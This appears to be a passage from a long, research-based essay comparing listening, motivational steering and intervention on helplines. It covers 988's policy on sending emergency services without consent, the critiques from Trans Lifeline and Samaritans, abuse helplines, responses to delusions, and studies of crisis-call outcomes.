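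To test whether a counsellor's direction matters, researchers in one trial gave problem drinkers non-directive counselling, a single feedback session, or motivational interviewing combined with feedback. The last group cut their heavy drinking significantly more than the others. This is evidence against only listening, as some helplines do, although the feedback may have contributed to the result.

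Defenders of the method can accept most of Polcin's argument, since a counsellor may warn a client after asking permission. SAMHSA's *A New Look at Motivation* (2019) allows for supportive confrontation within a trusting relationship, citing Polcin's research. The right amount of direction also seems to vary from client to client. Drug and Alcohol Findings, a British service that reviews addiction research, reports that some people resent someone else taking the lead, while others welcome it. It adds that matching the counsellor's style to the client's preference has mattered more consistently than other features of their relationship.

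### Steering without saying so

Other critics think the method steers clients too much and hides the steering. In their view, the counsellor has already decided what is right and gets clients to say it so that they will think it was their own idea.

Some of the techniques invite this suspicion. In UNC's *Motivational Interviewing Workshop* (2018), a client says he gets too scared to open up at Alcoholics Anonymous, and the helper replies, "Perhaps it's better to stay as-is." The helper presumably doesn't believe this and hopes the client will argue the other side. SAMHSA also recommends the "Columbo approach", named after the television detective, in which the counsellor keeps asking for clarification and appears unable to see any solution. Clients who later read the manual might feel tricked.

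The steering also works, at least on what people say. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When the therapist asked about not taking medication, 58% of the patients' next remarks argued against taking it and 8% argued for it. After questions about both sides, 36% argued for it and 19% against. Patients had reasons of both kinds, and the therapist's question strongly affected which ones they gave. The counsellor in the sister's conversation likewise put "you miss him" last and never took up her question about how to get an apology.

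Defenders reply that all listeners steer the person they are listening to. Rogers showed more warmth after some remarks than others, and a counsellor who knows where they are steering a client can at least explain it. Defenders add that the method draws on the client's own values, and that clients remain free to refuse. These arguments are convincing for a man who goes to an alcohol clinic, because he knows the counsellor will discuss his drinking. They are less convincing for the sister, who wanted an apology but ended up planning a letter.

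Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who wrote the method's main textbook, advise counsellors to stay neutral and explore both sides equally when no choice is clearly better, as when someone is deciding whether to donate a kidney. But the counsellor still has to judge which decisions are of that kind, and one who is sure that families should reconcile may not notice that there is anything to judge.

The simplest remedy is to steer openly. The counsellor could tell the sister, "You asked how to get an apology, but you keep saying that you miss him. Which would you like to talk about?" This would be a small change for practitioners, who already agree on an agenda with clients and ask permission before giving information. If she still chooses the apology, the counsellor should help her think about that, or say plainly why they would rather not.

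## The case for overriding the caller's wishes

Counsellors who use motivational interviewing leave the client free to refuse, as do listening volunteers and advice columnists. People who work with emergencies think this freedom has limits when a caller is about to die, is hurting someone else, or holds a belief that has no basis in reality. They argue that going along with such a caller fails either the caller or someone the caller could harm.

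### The rules on an American crisis line

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 American crisis centres that share one number. It received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and spring 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which every centre has to follow, requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, even with someone who only wants to talk about a divorce. A companion guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, sets two questions: whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can use their own words, but should ask within about five minutes, or five to seven messages by text.

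If the person has had such thoughts, the counsellor explores how much they want to die, whether they intend to act, whether they are capable of it, and what might hold them back. The risk counts as imminent if the counsellor believes the person is likely to die or be seriously hurt very soon unless someone acts. Even then, the counsellor must start with the least intrusive step that could work. The caller might agree on a safety plan, ask a friend to come over, or accept a visit from a mobile crisis team of mental health workers.

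Counsellors should send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, but they must do so if the caller can't or won't do anything to stay safe, or has already begun an attempt. A supervisor must be available at all hours and review every request for emergency services afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. The guide calls this accountability essential "when an individual's right to choose is taken away".

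988 defends the rule in a 2024 statement on why it may involve the police. It argues first that suicidal people are usually ambivalent, especially if they ring a service whose stated purpose is to prevent suicide. It also argues that suicidal distress narrows people's thinking, so they can't see other ways to relieve their pain. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may also impair their judgment.

Drink and psychosis justify overriding only some callers. Narrowed thinking could apply to almost anyone who is suicidal, so accepting it as a reason comes close to disregarding every suicidal person's refusal. The argument from ambivalence is more respectful, because it appeals to something the caller also wants, but ringing to talk doesn't amount to asking for the police.

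### When someone rings about a relative

The sister in the invented letter might also ring 988 to ask about her brother. The guide tells counsellors to find out what such a caller knows about the other person's risk and, where possible, to speak to that person directly, perhaps by bringing them into the call. A counsellor might say:

> Before we talk about an apology, has anyone heard from your brother in these four months? Has he ever said he wanted to die, or that the family would be better off without him? If he has, we could try ringing him together now. If nobody knows how he is, who could go and see him today? I also ask everyone who contacts us whether they've thought about suicide themselves. Have you? If he's safe and just angry with you, I'd like to hear what happened between you.

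The counsellor asks the questions the listening volunteer left out, and leaves the sister's own question until last. But debts and silence do not amount to imminent risk. The man might be avoiding her, and sending the police would humiliate him again after his secret has already been exposed.

Counsellors send help more readily when they hear about the danger second-hand. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analysed reports from 163 centres for April to September 2021. Emergency services became involved in 48% of imminent-risk calls from third parties, and were sent more often without the consent of the person at risk than with it. When a worried relative calls, the counsellor can't negotiate a safety plan with the person at risk, and the relative can't answer for them.

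### What counsellors did on 491 calls

Before the network had a policy on imminent risk, its counsellors often did too little. In one study from the early 2000s, researchers listened in on 33 calls in which a suicide attempt was under way. Eight callers changed their minds, and counsellors were known to have sent help to six more. In the other 19 calls, the danger did not visibly decrease. These results led the network to write its first rules on imminent risk.

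Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, examined what counsellors did once the rules existed. Between February and September 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after each call they judged to involve imminent risk. They reported 491 such calls.

| What the counsellor reported | All 491 calls | The 99 calls with an attempt in progress |
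|---|---|---|
| Sent emergency services with the caller's agreement | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| Sent emergency services without it | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| Reduced the risk enough that the caller didn't need emergency services | 39.1% | 10.1% |

Callers agreed to at least one step to keep themselves safe on 76.4% of the calls. This figure overlaps with the 24.6%, because counsellors still sent help to some of these callers against their wishes. When an attempt was in progress, counsellors sent emergency services on about 77% of calls, twice the 38% in an earlier study by Gould's team.

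The forms also provide evidence about 988's reasons for overriding callers. Counsellors thought 24% of the callers were intoxicated and 8% were out of touch with reality, though they often couldn't tell. They saw clear ambivalence about dying in only a third of callers, and little or none in 45%. Callers can be ambivalent without showing it on the telephone, and ringing a crisis line may itself be a sign of ambivalence. Still, the counsellors who made these decisions usually lacked the evidence of ambivalence that the policy relies on.

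Volunteers acted without the caller's agreement on 43% of their imminent-risk calls, compared with 24% for paid staff. Volunteers worked an average of 6.6 hours a week and paid staff 28.5, so practice may explain the gap, but the researchers could not separate the effect of hours worked from that of volunteer status. Either way the result is uncomfortable, because whether the police come to a caller's door should not depend on who answers the call.

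Counsellors forced help on 18% of the callers who engaged well with them, compared with 54% of those who engaged poorly. Listening may have made coercion unnecessary. But callers who had already made up their minds would also have been harder to engage, and a counsellor who had just sent an ambulance against someone's will may have remembered the conversation as a bad one.

The study by Gould and colleagues contains no evidence on whether overriding callers' wishes saved them. The researchers could not ethically ask people in such danger for consent to follow them up, so they relied on the counsellors' accounts. They say they could not tell whether the counsellors had judged the risk correctly or chosen the best response. Studies of other calls have followed callers for longer, but they can't show what would have happened to the same person if nobody had come.

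### Helplines that refuse, and one that has exceptions

Trans Lifeline, an American helpline where transgender people answer calls from other transgender people, won't send anyone to a caller unless the caller asks. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists only two other grounds for calling the authorities: a credible threat to someone else, and laws on reporting child abuse. Callers often begin by asking, "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?"

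The charity argues that the intervention itself can make its callers more suicidal. Police may mistreat them. An ambulance at the door may reveal to a family that their child is transgender, and some young people have lost their homes as a result. A hospital bill can push a poor caller into homelessness, and a record of forced treatment can make it harder to get gender-related medical care later. The charity adds that people won't talk freely, even about ordinary matters, if they fear that saying the wrong thing will bring the police.

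In 2015 Trans Lifeline surveyed about 800 transgender Americans. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they had felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. This is good evidence of mistrust, although a survey by a helpline founded on this principle may have attracted people who shared it. The charity says it sees better results when callers can trust it, but gives no figures on what happened to callers who were in immediate danger.

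Samaritans once went further than almost any other helpline in respecting a caller's choice. Mishara and Weisstub's *Resolving Ethical Dilemmas in Suicide Prevention* contrasts its respect for a caller's right to decide to die with American lines' duty to intervene during an attempt. The difference is now smaller. Samaritans says on its page for callers that it will break confidentiality to call an ambulance for someone who "appears to be incapable of making rational decisions". It may also contact other services when an identifiable child or vulnerable adult is at risk of harm.

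The list has no separate exception for suicide, so the volunteer's judgment of whether the caller is thinking rationally matters a great deal, and that is hard to judge in a quarter of an hour. Volunteers also can't see callers' numbers, and often couldn't send help to someone who won't say where they are.

Samaritans uses these exceptions regularly. According to its *Our principles*, volunteers raised 3,790 concerns about callers' safety in a single year, and the charity contacted outside services such as the ambulance service or police 1,198 times. That total includes children and people at risk from others, and some callers may have agreed to the contact. A separate hotline, Samaritans NYC, keeps closer to the old principle. Its *24-hour crisis hotline* promises not to trace calls or send police or an ambulance without consent.

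### The price of sending help, and of not sending it

Forced intervention is rare as a share of all calls. Drapeau, who works for 988's operator, Vibrant Emotional Health, found that centres reporting their figures sent emergency services on about 2% of calls between late 2019 and 2023. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* puts the share sent without consent at around 1%. But 988 has answered millions of calls, so if that rate has held, more than 100,000 calls since 2022 have ended in forced intervention.

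Critics doubt the official figure of 2%. *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024), a report that Trans Lifeline helped to fund, cites a 2022 survey in which crisis centres in 21 states sent police on an average of 3.6% of calls, and on 17.3% in the highest state. The survey included centres outside 988, so it doesn't refute the official figure. But that figure is based on incomplete data that centres chose to report, and averages hide large differences between centres. In 2007, one centre sent help on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%.

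Leigh and colleagues surveyed 210 people who had been through a mental health crisis and interviewed 26. Some described police violence, forced medication and assault after a hotline sent help. Others had learned to hold back on the phone. One described the suicide questions as "this gate that you have to pass". Another, who has suicidal thoughts all the time, rings to stop them becoming dangerous but finds that the word "suicide" causes alarm. The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are.

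Even so, in a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that ringing 988 would bring the police, and 40% worried that they would be forced to go to hospital. Some of those people would no doubt ring anyway.

988 Lifeline concedes most of the harms its critics describe. It acknowledges the "questionable efficacy of a law enforcement response", warns that police encounters can be fatal, and says the trauma and shame of a forced intervention can deter people from seeking help again. It now requires centres to look for alternatives to calling the police. After an earlier revision of the policy, Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that little had changed in practice.

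Nobody can identify the callers who would have died if the ambulance had not come, or the people who died because they were afraid to ring, so neither side can count the people who matter most to its argument. The evidence does distinguish an attempt in progress from other cases, because the counsellor does not have to predict whether the caller will make one. The caller may soon be unable to speak, and if they were ambivalent they will have no chance to change their mind. Holding back then risks a preventable death, which is a strong reason to send help.

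The case is much weaker when nothing has happened yet and the counsellor has to guess whether the caller will attempt suicide. Leigh and colleagues cite a review of 50 years of research in which experts predicted suicide about as well as a coin toss. Most of that research concerned the following months or years, so it doesn't fairly test a counsellor's judgment about tonight. But Drapeau quotes a psychiatrist's warning that the word "imminent" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists", because the risk can change from one minute to the next. A counsellor who is unsure has good reason to keep talking, and to send a mental health team before armed police.

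Callers should also know a helpline's rule on overriding their wishes before they speak. Leigh and colleagues complain that 988 advertises itself as confidential without saying that it may send police. A plain warning would make some people more guarded, but they could choose a line like Trans Lifeline instead. Those who stayed would not feel tricked.

### Keeping an abusive caller on the line

Trans Lifeline and Samaritans disagree about suicide, but both will act on a serious threat to another person. A caller can't consent to harm on someone else's behalf. Most helplines rarely hear such threats, but a few exist to talk to people who are already harming others.

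The Respect Phoneline in Britain and the Men's Referral Service in Australia take calls from people who are violent or controlling towards their partners. Their workers try to avoid collusion, which means supporting a person's excuses for the harm by agreeing or staying silent. They also have to keep the caller on the line, because his partner is no safer if he hangs up.

Suppose a man rings because his wife has taken the children to her sister's. He admits pushing her, but says she had been winding him up all evening and he lost control. If the worker said, "Things get heated when you're both under stress," that would be collusion, because it makes the push partly her doing. Calling him an abuser would probably end the call. The worker might instead say, "I'm glad you told me that. What did you do just before you pushed her, and where were the children?" If he says again that he lost control,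 the worker might ask whether he ever pushes his boss when he's angry with him.

A worker on a helpline for abusive men supports the caller's decision to ring but doesn't endorse his account of the evening. When he talks about what his partner did, the worker keeps bringing him back to what he did. The counsellors on MensLine Australia also declined to agree with complaints about wives, but they were trying to stay neutral, whereas a worker on a line for abusive men isn't neutral about violence. Unlike a player in Synanon's Game, the worker attacks the excuse but leaves the man some dignity, so that he has a reason to stay and talk.

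Workers who take this approach can misjudge callers. Some violent men describe themselves as victims, and some people who ring to confess were defending themselves. A worker who treats every explanation as an excuse would make the same mistake as a group that treats every denial as proof. Respect runs a separate line for male victims, and workers on both lines have to consider who is afraid of whom.

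Stop It Now! takes calls from people worried about their sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children, and from their relatives. In Britain callers can stay anonymous, which lets someone ask for help before he has harmed a child. Workers tell callers at the start that they will inform the authorities if a caller gives his name and they learn that a child is at risk. The caller can then talk about his thoughts, but can't confess abuse and expect the helpline to keep it secret. A worker may accept that he did not choose his attraction and still reject any suggestion that a child wanted sexual contact or that looking at abusive images hurts nobody.

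The research organisation NatCen evaluated the British and Irish helpline in 2014. Callers said it had helped them recognise and change risky behaviour, for example by altering how they used the internet, and they valued workers who were frank without being hostile. These accounts are encouraging, but nobody could check whether children were safer. Callers were describing their own conduct, and those who went on to offend had strong reasons not to take part.

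Evidence on domestic abuse comes mostly from the long group programmes that helplines refer men to. In Project Mirabal (2015), the sociologists Liz Kelly and Nicole Westmarland asked women about partners who had attended programmes accredited by Respect. The share who reported being injured fell from 61% before the programme to 2% a year after it began. Asking the women was a much better test than asking the men, but some women left the study, perhaps including those whose partners had not improved. Months of group work are also very different from one call, so the result supports getting a man into a programme but can't show that the call itself changed him.

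### Why lines for victims don't say "leave"

Helplines for victims of domestic abuse follow almost the opposite rule on advice. Their workers avoid telling a caller to leave, even when they think she is in grave danger. An abusive partner has often taken over her decisions, and a worker who gave her orders would be doing the same. The caller also knows better than anyone what sets her partner off.

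Leaving can be dangerous too. In a study of 11 American cities, Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues (2003) compared women killed by a partner or former partner with other abused women. The odds of being killed were about nine times as high for women who had separated from a highly controlling partner. Some of these men may have been more dangerous from the start, so the figure doesn't mean that women should stay. But "just leave" is bad advice without a plan for where to go, whom to tell and how to get out safely.

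Workers on domestic abuse lines still tell a caller that the abuse isn't her fault, which is what Ellie Tesher should have told the woman whose boyfriend held a gun to her head. They may also say that the warning signs worry them. They challenge her belief that she deserves the abuse, but they let her decide whether to leave. Much as on other lines, they may override her wishes and call the police if the abuser is breaking down the door or hurting a child.

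### Neither arguing with a delusion nor agreeing with it

A delusion is a false belief that evidence doesn't shift, such as a conviction that the neighbours are sending threats through the wall. A caller who has one usually wants the helper to believe it. Mental Health First Aid, an Australian training programme that many countries have adopted, teaches people not to argue with the belief or dismiss it, and not to encourage it or pretend to share it.

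A helper might tell the man who is frightened of his neighbours, "That sounds terrifying, and you've hardly slept." If he asks whether the helper believes him, an honest answer would be, "I don't think your neighbours are doing that, but I can tell that you're frightened, and I'd like to help with that." This validates his fear without accepting his explanation. The conversation can then move to his sleep, whether he feels safe tonight, and whether he would see a doctor.

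Arguing with the caller is likely to make him defend his belief and see the helper as another enemy. Agreeing may calm him briefly, but it strengthens his belief, and he may stop trusting the helper if he later recovers. Silence is also risky because he may take it for agreement.

The rule rests mainly on expert opinion. Langlands and colleagues (2008) drew up the programme's advice on psychosis by asking clinicians, carers and people who had experienced it which actions they would recommend, and kept those that a large majority of each group endorsed. The agreement of people who have had delusions is some evidence for the rule, but the study did not test it by comparing callers who were treated according to it with callers who were treated differently.

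Research on treatment gives it indirect support. In 1973 the psychologist Fraser Watts and two colleagues worked with three patients who had long-standing delusions. They avoided contradicting the patients, started with the parts of the belief the patients held least firmly, and asked them to argue against it themselves. The patients became less certain. A small comparison by Milton, Patwa and Hafner (1978) favoured this method over direct confrontation. Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which therapist and patient examine the evidence together, has since brought small average improvements in trials. These findings are a reason not to argue on the telephone, but they don't justify a volunteer attempting the therapy, because they come from planned courses of treatment with trained therapists.

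A helper on the telephone also can't be certain that a belief is a delusion. A woman who says her husband is tracking her through her phone may be ill or may be right. "That must be frightening. What have you noticed?" is a good reply in both cases, because it doesn't dismiss the tracking or confirm it. If she then says she is going to hurt him before he can hurt her, the helper has to deal with a threat to a third person, whether or not the tracking is real.

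## What monitored calls and follow-up interviews show

Supporters of each of these five positions expect callers to do better with the kind of help that position recommends. Crisis lines are a good place to test this, because helpers there talk to strangers and some centres let researchers monitor calls. Most of the research compares listening with more directive help. Most of the callers studied were suicidal, so the findings are a less reliable guide to family quarrels.

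The main method is silent monitoring, in which a researcher listens to a call without the caller or helper knowing that this particular call is being monitored. The researcher notes what the helper does and judges the caller's state at the beginning and end. This avoids relying on the helper's memory or asking a distressed caller to fill in a form. But the researcher has to judge a stranger's mood by voice alone, and learns nothing about what happens after the call.

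### Acceptance and advice on 617 calls

People at Montreal's suicide prevention centre disagreed about whether to teach volunteers a particular method, and nobody had good evidence on which style worked best. Mishara and Daigle (1997) investigated this in *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers*. Their observers listened to 617 calls between 263 suicidal people and 110 volunteers at the Montreal centre and another in Sherbrooke, Quebec. Ethics committees did not allow recording, so the observers had to sort each of the volunteers' 66,953 responses into one of 20 categories as they heard it. When two observers listened to the same call, they chose the same category 86% of the time.

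Neither centre taught a style, so the volunteers followed their own habits. A statistical procedure divided the calls into two groups by the mix of volunteers' responses. In 391 calls, volunteers used more acceptance and approval, a style Mishara and Daigle called Rogerian, after Carl Rogers. In the other 226, volunteers asked more investigating questions, gave more information and advice, and made more remarks that the observers classed as rejection.

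| Result | More non-directive calls | More directive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's depressed mood eased, according to the observer | 16% | 10% |
| Suicide became less urgent, according to the volunteer | 28% | 25% |
| Caller and volunteer agreed on a plan | 72% | 61% |
| Caller hung up before the end | 11% | 20% |

The plan was an agreement not to attempt suicide and to take further steps, such as contacting the centre again. The small difference in urgency could easily be chance, and most callers' mood did not visibly change with either style. Still, the more accepting volunteers did better on the other three measures.

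Nobody at these centres only listened, so the findings don't show that pure listening works best. Even on the most accepting calls, the volunteers assessed the risk of suicide and tried to agree on a plan, which took directive questions and suggestions. Mishara and Daigle warn against dropping these, and note that volunteers learn to give orders such as "Put down the gun" when the danger is high. The study didn't test calls in which the volunteer leaves every decision to the caller, as a Samaritans volunteer might.

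Greater use of non-directive responses was associated with a larger fall in the urgency of risk, and with more agreements, only among people who were not long-term repeat callers. Repeat callers' mood improved more with an accepting volunteer, but the urgency of their risk did not vary with the volunteer's style. Mishara and Daigle suggest that one conversation is unlikely to resolve a long-standing difficulty. This gives some support to the worry about callers like John, who told a chat service the same story several times a week.

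The difference in hang-ups may be weaker evidence against directive volunteers than it looks, because an early hang-up can itself make a call look directive. Volunteers presumably ask most of their investigating questions early in a call. If a caller hangs up after three minutes, those questions make up much of the conversation, however the volunteer meant to continue. The researchers recognised part of this problem and found much the same two groups when they left out calls of a minute or less, but that check would still include calls that ended after three or four minutes.

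The observers who rated the caller's mood also heard the volunteer, so an observer who liked a gentle style might have heard more improvement on the gentle calls. The centres later learned of three suicide attempts, all after non-directive calls. Three is far too few to count against the style, but a rating at the end of a call can reveal little about what happens to the caller afterwards.

### Fourteen helplines and a different result

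Ten years later, Mishara and a larger team published a study of 14 American helplines. Observers monitored 2,611 calls, and the team analysed the 1,431 that involved a crisis. Callers did better when helpers showed empathy and respect, took a supportive approach, made good contact and worked through problems with them. Active listening made no measurable difference.

Suppose the woman who fell out with her brother rings a line that uses collaborative problem-solving. She says the problem is getting him to apologise. The worker might ask, "If he apologised tomorrow, what would be different?" If she says they would be talking again, she and the worker can turn to a new problem, that he doesn't answer the phone. The worker then asks what she has tried and what else might reach him, and perhaps suggests writing a letter or asking a cousin who still sees him to help. By the end she has chosen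 something to do this week. The worker contributes ideas, which a Samaritans volunteer would not do, but doesn't decide for her as a columnist might.

The American and Canadian results seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. In Quebec, the calls labelled Rogerian contained more acceptance and approval, but reflection, the technique most people associate with Rogers, was more common in the directive calls. The American study counted empathy, respect and support separately from active listening. Callers in both studies did better with helpers who seemed to accept and support them, and neither study showed that reflecting callers' words back to them helped by itself. Elliott and colleagues found much the same about reflections in psychotherapy.

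Every Quebec call also included some problem-solving, because volunteers had to work towards an agreement. Extra acceptance may help when a volunteer is already working on the problem, while listening skills may do much less if the problem is never addressed. If so, callers need both, and each study found an effect for whichever one varied more between its helpers.

Very bad calls may explain some of the American result too. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), a review of 33 studies, reports that helpers in the American study did not ask half the callers about suicidal thoughts. On 15.6% of calls the helpers fell below minimum standards, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four cases the helper told a caller to go ahead and kill himself. With calls like these in the sample, empathy and respect would be associated with better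 outcomes even if more of them made no difference among decent helpers. The American study is good evidence that contempt is harmful, but weaker evidence that an already kind helper should try to be kinder.

### Listening first, then solving the problem

A counsellor may need to listen at one point in a conversation and help with a solution at another, and totals for the whole conversation would not show that change. Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021), in *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, examined how counsellors' behaviour changed within each of 269 online chats at a crisis centre in British Columbia, all with suicidal adults using the service for the first time. Coders classed everything the counsellors did to help as either active listening or problem-solving, and judged that 202 of the chats had ended well and 67 had not.

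Counsellors began both successful and unsuccessful chats with roughly 85% listening, then moved towards problem-solving. This shift continued throughout the successful chats, but in the unsuccessful ones it slowed, levelled off and eventually reversed. The difference over whole chats was small. Problem-solving made up 37% of what counsellors did in the successful chats and 33% in the unsuccessful ones.

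Cox and colleagues suggest that in the unsuccessful chats counsellors may have moved to solutions before the client trusted them, and then gone back to listening to repair the relationship. But they may also have gone back to listening because the client was still desperate and there was little else they could do. The evidence for this return to listening is also weaker than it looks. On the researchers' fitted curve it starts at about the sixtieth turn, while the average chat had only 31 turns, so very few chats can have lasted that long. There is better evidence that counsellors moved towards problem-solving faster in the chats that ended well.

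Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) found a similar pattern at Crisis Text Line, a free American text-message helpline, in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*. After a conversation, the service asked texters whether they felt better, the same or worse. The researchers used the answers to compare the 40 most successful of 113 counsellors with the 40 least successful. Between 66% and 86% of the texters who answered felt better after talking to a counsellor in the top group, compared with 42% to 59% in the bottom group.

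The successful counsellors found out sooner what was troubling the texter and spent more of the conversation on what to do about it. Their conversations were also longer, so they were not rushing. When texters opened with nearly identical messages, the successful counsellors wrote longer replies and used fewer stock phrases. About 13% of their replies checked that they had understood, with words such as "that sounds like", compared with 4% in the other group. These checks seem to partly explain why they identified the problem sooner.

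Althoff and colleagues also found that texters who wrote more about other people, and less about themselves, more often felt better afterwards. Texters were slightly more likely to mention other people just after the counsellor had. This may slightly support bringing the absent party into the conversation, as Carolyn Hax tries to do in her column. The link may also arise because people who are less distressed find it easier to think about others.

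When asked whether a conversation was helpful, texters seem to value acknowledgement most. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) introduces a way to measure whether a counsellor's message looks back at what the texter has said or moves forward to a next step. Messages containing "sounds frustrating" tend to follow a narrow range of complaints, so they count as looking back. Messages asking whether the texter has confided in anyone tend to get a narrow range of answers, such as a sister or a friend, so they count as moving forward.

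Across 234,433 conversations, counsellors looked back at what texters had said more in the conversations that texters rated as helpful. In the longest conversations, counsellors did less looking back and less pushing forward. The service's staff suggested that people who don't feel heard keep returning to the same worries, and its training material warns that some texters go over their troubles repeatedly without making progress. Acknowledgement without any push forward may therefore keep a person talking without helping them much.

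Both results can be true, because someone may call a conversation helpful when the counsellor understood them, and feel better when they have something to try. Both also depend on survey replies, which followed only 19% of conversations in the study by Althoff and colleagues and 26% in the one by Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil. Texters who had given up on the conversation were probably less likely to reply.

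### What happened when counsellors had better training

The studies described so far compare helpers who chose their own style. The best evidence that changing what counsellors do can change how callers feel is a randomised trial that Madelyn Gould's team published in 2013. Centres in the American network now called 988 received Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training at different times, so the researchers could compare counsellors who had taken the course with those who had not yet taken it. Silent monitors listened to 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009.

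Hoffberg and colleagues report that callers' odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call were 1.74 times as high with a trained counsellor. The odds of seeming less overwhelmed were 1.46 times as high, and the odds of seeming less depressed or more hopeful were each about 1.3 times as high. These effects are moderate, but they came from a course that a centre could give its staff.

According to SPRC's *ASIST’s Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary of the trial, the trained counsellors kept callers on the line longer than the others did. They also asked more about callers' reasons for living, their mixed feelings about dying, and the friends or relatives who might help. The better results were associated with these differences. The trained counsellors were no more likely than the others to show empathy, build rapport, validate callers or let them talk about their feelings.

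Asking a suicidal caller what they might live for is a very gentle challenge, because it questions their plan to die. It also resembles motivational interviewing, because the caller has to supply the reasons. The trial therefore gives some support to helpers who do more than listen. But it tested the whole course rather than that question alone, and part of the benefit may have come simply from longer calls. The trial also doesn't show that empathy is unnecessary, because the untrained counsellors may have been just as empathetic to begin with.

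### What 437 callers said afterwards

Other researchers interview the callers. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults who had been suicidal when they rang one of 12 American centres in 2020 or 2021. The interviews took place an average of 13 days after the call. The interviewers did not work for the centres, but the organisation that runs the line paid for the study and one of its staff was an author.

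Among the callers, 88.1% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves (69.6% said "a lot" and 18.5% "a little"). Nearly 98% said it had helped them, and only three people said it had made things worse. But 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again since the call, including many who said it had helped.

When interviewed, 111 callers said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their thoughts when they rang. Yet only 44 said the question about whether the call had stopped them did not apply because they had not been at risk of acting. Even allowing for those who said the call had not stopped them or gave no answer, at least 57 people credited it with preventing something they had described as not at all likely. The figure therefore does not mean that 88 out of 100 callers would otherwise have died. Those 57 may have meant that the call stopped things from getting that far, or they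 may have wanted to thank someone who had been kind.

The people who agreed to talk were probably not typical either. Counsellors asked callers for permission at the end of the call, so the interviews left out anyone who had hung up. They did not ask callers who needed emergency services, which excluded the people most likely to be angry about an ambulance or the police. Of the 1,169 callers they asked, 900 agreed. The researchers chose 642 of those and interviewed about seven in ten of them. The interviews are good evidence that many callers valued the service, but they provide little evidence about the callers it served worst.

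Gould and colleagues also asked callers to score their counsellor on three things. The score for connection covered listening, empathy and making the caller feel welcome. The score for collaborative problem-solving covered helping with the problem, treating the caller as a partner in looking for ways to cope, and leaving them feeling more capable. The third score was for dealing with safety. Callers who gave higher scores on any of these were more likely to say that the call had helped a lot and had stopped them from killing themselves. They were also less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call.

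The link with later suicidal thoughts is the most interesting because it concerns more than whether callers liked the conversation. But callers gave all their answers on the same day, so those who had had a good fortnight may have remembered the counsellor as warmer and more useful than those who had had a terrible one. Callers with a plan for a future crisis were more grateful but did not have fewer suicidal thoughts, and a referral to mental health services made no measurable difference to gratitude or suicidal thoughts.

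### Easy callers and good counsellors

None of these studies randomly assigned callers to an accepting or a directive helper, which matters because callers affect how helpers behave. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) gives the example of a counsellor who writes cheerful messages to a friendly texter. The texter feels better, but might have felt better with any counsellor, because friendly people may be easier to satisfy. A service that responded by telling all its counsellors to be cheerful would annoy people in worse trouble. In the paper's analysis of counselling conversations, simple comparisons often overstated the link between behaviour and outcome.

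Comparing counsellors over many conversations partly solves this problem, if they all get a similar mix of people. In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) report that Crisis Text Line assigns texters at random. They had an AI model score how well conversations had ended, and compared each counsellor's odd-numbered early conversations with the even-numbered ones. Counsellors who did well in one set tended to do well in the other, with a correlation of .45, so some counsellors do seem to be better than others. But a counsellor who moves quickly to solutions may also be warmer, quicker or better at spelling, and randomly assigning texters doesn't show which of these helps.

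The same study casts doubt on the idea that helpers learn mainly from experience. Nguyen and colleagues followed counsellors who had handled at least 125 conversations and compared their first 50 with their latest 50. On average the counsellors improved, but 36% didn't.

### A better mood at the end of the call

Most of the results above are changes measured during a call or at its end. Spahn and colleagues found that all nine telephone studies in their review reported less suicidal distress after the call, though the studies measured it in very different ways. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to ring when they feel at their worst, and many would feel a little better half an hour later without a call. Researchers can't easily find out how many, because they can't ethically leave a comparison group of suicidal callers without an answer.

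The choice of outcome can also determine which conversations count as failures. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), another study of Crisis Text Line, treats a conversation as unsuccessful if the texter stops replying. Many of those texters no doubt no longer wanted to talk, but others may have fallen asleep or gone to talk to a friend as the counsellor suggested.

How callers feel at the end of a call partly predicts how they fare later. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) reports on 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres, 380 of whom were assessed again within three weeks. Their hopelessness and psychological pain fell during the calls and kept falling afterwards. How much callers wanted to die when the call ended was the best predictor of whether they were suicidal later. That is a reason to take end-of-call ratings seriously, but only 35% of the callers were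 reassessed, and those doing worst may have been the hardest to reach.

A companion study, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), covered 1,617 people who had rung the same centres with other kinds of crisis. Half took part again within three weeks, and their distress had continued to fall. About a third of those who had received a mental health referral had followed it up. Nearly 12% reported suicidal thoughts during or since the call, although staff had recorded them as not suicidal. This supports 988's rule that counsellors should ask everyone about suicide.

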